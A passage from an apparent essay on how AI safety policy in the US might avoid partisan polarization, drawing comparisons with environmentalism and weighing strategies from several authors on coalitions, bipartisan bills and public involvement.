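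Karol also tested whether the gap arose because the parties had come to represent different places. He compared senators from states with one Democrat and one Republican, who answer to the same voters, and found about the same gap between them as in the whole Senate. Geography therefore cannot be the main explanation, and the alliances that Heninger emphasizes may have mattered. But in Karol (2019), *Red, Green, and Blue*, environmentalists seem to have had less choice about those alliances. They moved toward the Democrats because they were fighting business lobbies with ties to Republicans, then adjusted their positions to suit their new partners, supporting immigration reform and siding with unions on trade.

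AI safety groups face different opponents than environmental groups do. AI companies disagree with each other about regulation, and the largest political groups on both sides fund both Republicans and Democrats. Environmental groups' money and endorsements now go overwhelmingly to Democrats. If AI companies gave up on Democrats, safety groups might be pushed toward that party, as environmentalists were.

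### Keeping AI risk out of party conflict

Heninger advises other movements to find allies in both parties, and to keep looking for them after partisanship begins. He also warns them against badly designed bills, whose defeat can rally the opposition, and against adopting their allies' other causes. Some AI safety advocates go further and want to keep their distance from AI ethics, a field that deals with bias and other present harms and has more supporters on the left.

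Arnold and Toner give nearly the opposite advice. They think that the people who fear catastrophe and the people who worry about present harms have weakened each other by feuding while industry lobbyists gained ground. They want the two groups to cooperate on measures that would help with both kinds of danger:

- hiring more government experts on AI
- developing better ways to measure what AI systems can do
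- having independent auditors check AI companies
- tracking accidents and other incidents
- making clear who is liable for harm

Experience since 2023 suggests that cooperating on particular measures is safer than combining them in one package. Biden's order covered both dangerous models and racial equity, and Republicans promised to repeal all of it. The FRONTIER Act, which has equal numbers of sponsors from each party, would require audits and incident reports, two of the measures on Arnold and Toner's list. Broad coalitions of unions, evangelicals and state officials also did well against the moratorium in 2025, when they only had to agree on what they opposed.

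Others doubt that such tactics matter much. They think any issue that American voters care about enough will become partisan, whatever advocates do, because politicians will use it against each other. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht defends a milder version of this view. He argues that once AI is a major political issue, policy will depend more on voters' general mood than on the facts about AI, and politicians will connect AI to whatever they already campaign on. He thinks Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would eventually have turned against AI companies even if safety advocates had never spoken to them, because they had been attacking large corporations for years.

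The record does not support the strongest form of this view. Data centers, the most prominent AI issue of the 2026 campaign, divided politicians by party, but many Republican voters opposed them too. Protecting children from chatbots has also attracted a lot of attention and has supporters in both parties. Heninger found that books mentioned several major environmental problems less often after the early 1990s, just as the parties were moving apart on environmentalism. So attention to an issue and party division over it can each increase without the other. Whether party leaders take opposite sides seems to matter more, and advocates have a little influence over that.

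Leicht wants advocates and companies to settle the policies that require precision, such as rules for frontier AI, before the public gets involved. For issues that will become prominent anyway, such as job losses, he wants them to prepare sensible proposals that politicians can use later. He hopes campaign money can help steer fights in Congress away from party conflict. But he admits in *The Flood* that heavy industry spending has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI at all.

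Keeping the public out of such decisions seems undemocratic, and Leicht says this objection keeps him up at night. He answers that elected officials are entitled to attempt a solution first and let voters judge the result. But careless measures can also pass when the public isn't paying attention. The House passed the moratorium on state AI laws with so little notice that one Republican who voted for it found out about it only afterward.
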